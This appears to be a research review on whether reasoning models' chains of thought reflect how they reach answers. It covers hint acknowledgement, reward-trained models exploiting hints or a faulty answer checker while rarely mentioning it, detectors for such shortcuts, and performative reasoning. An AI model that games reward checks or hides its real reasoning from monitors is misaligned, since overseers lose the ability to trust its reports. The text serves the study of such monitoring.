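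Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, all of which he lists as trained at least partly by reinforcement learning. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs across all the models. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these runs. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The low figures for Claude and R1 are therefore not typical of reasoning models.

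The exact rates depend on the classification method. Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. His keyword count also found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of thinking tokens but only 28.6% of final answers, which he interprets as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these counts, because a final answer is much shorter and has less room to mention anything, and a keyword count can't distinguish a hint the model used from one it considered and rejected.

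When a model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the hint's content may not have caused the switch. If the model is close to undecided, almost any extra sentence in the prompt could change its answer, and with four options the new answer will sometimes be the hinted one. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how often this happens.

Models also seem to acknowledge some kinds of hints more often than others. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may leave out a helpful hint because it has checked the hint and found it correct.

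When a hint influences a model's answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the text omits a cause, but the written steps may still have helped produce the answer. For example, a model that reads that an expert favours B may look for arguments for B, write them down and use them to reach its answer. In that case, the hint determined which steps the model wrote, and those steps produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends the related claim that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, using Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that had no special training for long reasoning. Relying on the hint is still a shortcut in the sense used here, since the answer fails when the hint is wrong.

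The evidence on reward training is mixed. Young reports Chen and colleagues' finding that rewarding correct outcomes made models somewhat more open about hints, but the improvement soon levelled off. When the training environment taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, are more hopeful about ordinary reward training. They describe it as aligning the written reasoning spontaneously, but warn that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor of its text can make the text less informative. The two positions are compatible if the effect depends on whether models can earn the reward by a trick.

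### Answers that come too early

A model that has taken a shortcut has its answer before it writes the steps, so its confidence should be high from the start. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* tests this on answers that pass only while a hint or a loophole is present. In one setting, the prompt includes an answer attributed to a Stanford professor. In the other two, the researchers trained the models with GRPO, either on mathematics problems whose index number was always the answer or with a checking program that wrongly accepted any answer divisible by 5. The tests also included matching versions for programming questions, and the models were Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B.

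The method interrupts the model after each written step, forces it to begin its final answer, and looks at the probabilities *p*<sub>*i*</sub> that it assigns to every possible next token. Its confidence is

*C* = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

which is zero for complete certainty and falls as the probabilities spread out. A model that is evenly split between two tokens scores −0.69, and one that gives 99% to one token and 1% to another scores −0.06. The detector adds up the confidence over the whole solution, and flags the solution if the total exceeds a threshold set on labelled examples. It does not need to know the right answer.

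The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B. As with probes, guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are real shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the detector flags. For comparison, GPT-4o read the written reasoning and judged it directly.

| Setting | Task | AUC | F1 | F1 of GPT-4o reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt | Mathematics | 0.784 | 0.732 | 0.641 |
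| | Code | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.627 |
| Hidden pattern in training | Mathematics | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.622 |
| | Code | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.384 |
| Faulty check in training | Mathematics | 0.928 | 0.906 | 0.602 |
| | Code | 0.773 | 0.796 | 0.522 |

Confidence was a better guide than the text, by a wide margin when the model had learned the shortcut through reward training. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models whose written steps conceal how they got the answer, though the researchers had planted the shortcut and the models were small. On programming questions with an open hint, the detector was barely better than GPT-4o.

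Another weakness is that some of the cases labeled as shortcuts may reflect only ordinary unreliability. The researchers chose hard questions, and a model that solves such a question one time in three will often fail once the hint is removed, even if it never used the hint.

When asked how likely an answer was to pass on mathematics with an open hint, the models gave estimates with an AUC of 0.283, worse than guessing, because they reported less confidence in answers they had taken from the hint. The study compares this to deliberate underperformance. A simpler explanation is that an answer copied from a hint deserves less confidence than one the model derived.

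#### Early answers in large reasoning models

Early confidence is suspicious only when the question is hard for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models trained with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer by using a probe on the model's activations, forcing the model to answer at once, and asking another language model whether the text so far had settled on an answer.

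On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the beginning, long before the text showed an answer. The models kept writing as if they were still deciding, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, especially for R1. Stopping the models once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

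Much of the written reasoning on MMLU therefore did not contribute to the answer, but that does not mean the models used a shortcut. Most MMLU questions ask for a fact, and someone who knows the fact needs no steps. Larger models also settled on their answers earlier than smaller ones on the same questions, as one would expect if early answers came from knowledge. The GPQA result matters more for reasoning, because there the steps seem to have contributed to the answers of a full-sized reward-trained model.

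Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so these behaviours are probably more than a learned style of writing. But the evidence that each one coincides with a shift in the prediction was inconsistent.

### Solutions in the hidden states

The written steps can also go wrong while the activations still hold something useful. Mehrafarin and colleagues ran each GSM8K problem twice, once with written steps and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They copied the activations of a single token from the written solution into the same layer of the answer-only run and let the model continue, repeating this for every token and about half the layers. For 99.5% of problems in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, at least one copy led to the right answer, including nearly all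 the problems where the written solution had been wrong. Both are instruction-tuned models without reward training for long reasoning.

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states often contain enough information to solve a problem that the written steps got wrong. But their test requires only one success among perhaps thousands of copies of activations per problem. This is lenient, like pass@k with a very large *k*, because a model that would solve a problem on some tries will probably do so at least once in that many. To check that the content of the copied activations mattered, they replaced the successful ones with random numbers of the same size, and 20.7% still gave the right answer. This is good evidence that the content matters for a given copy, but a search over thousands of random replacements might also have solved many of the problems.

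Another possible explanation is that, in many cases, the copied activations carried an instruction to work step by step more than they carried a solution. Copies from the first quarter of the written solution worked best, although the model had done little of the arithmetic by then. They worked mainly by making the model write out its steps after all. The answer was right 62.5% of the time when a copy led to a full written solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it led straight to a final answer. If this explanation is right, the experiment is further evidence that these models need the written steps.

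Ye and colleagues have a clearer example of information that a model holds but does not use. Keeping track of nested brackets requires knowing how many are still open. A probe could read this number from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, but Gemma got none of the bracket problems right when it wrote out its solutions. A test that scores only answers would miss that Gemma had part of what a correct method needs.

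#### An audit of eleven models

In February 2026, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used activation patching to measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning text. They replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a prompt without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They then did the same at an equal number of other tokens, as a control. If the falls are *R* for the reasoning and *K* for the control, the score at each layer is

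max(0, *R* − *K*) / (*R* + *K*)

with very small falls counted as zero. Falls of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.5, and equal falls give zero.

On 20 yes-or-no questions per model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.082 across its layers, while the much larger phi-4, without the reasoning training, averaged 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning makes a model depend more on the text. The pattern does not hold in the other family they tested, where Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which can also write extended reasoning, scored 0 and 0.0014, below the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Two unrelated models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical entries in every column of the results, which looks like a copying error.

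The low scores may be weak evidence about whether the written steps produce the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model can read the reasoning in its early layers and carry the information to other tokens, and patching the reasoning tokens after that has no effect. A more basic problem is that the models did not write the reasoning. The prompts contained facts and sub-questions from the dataset, so the audit measures how much a model uses text it was given.

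A fairer audit would patch a model's own thinking tokens and compare the model before and after reward training. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) makes that before-and-after comparison for models that rate image quality, a task without an exact right answer. For problems with checkable answers, the base models and RLVR-trained versions that Yue and colleagues compared would be good subjects to test, since any difference in how much the answers depend on the written steps would have to come from the training.
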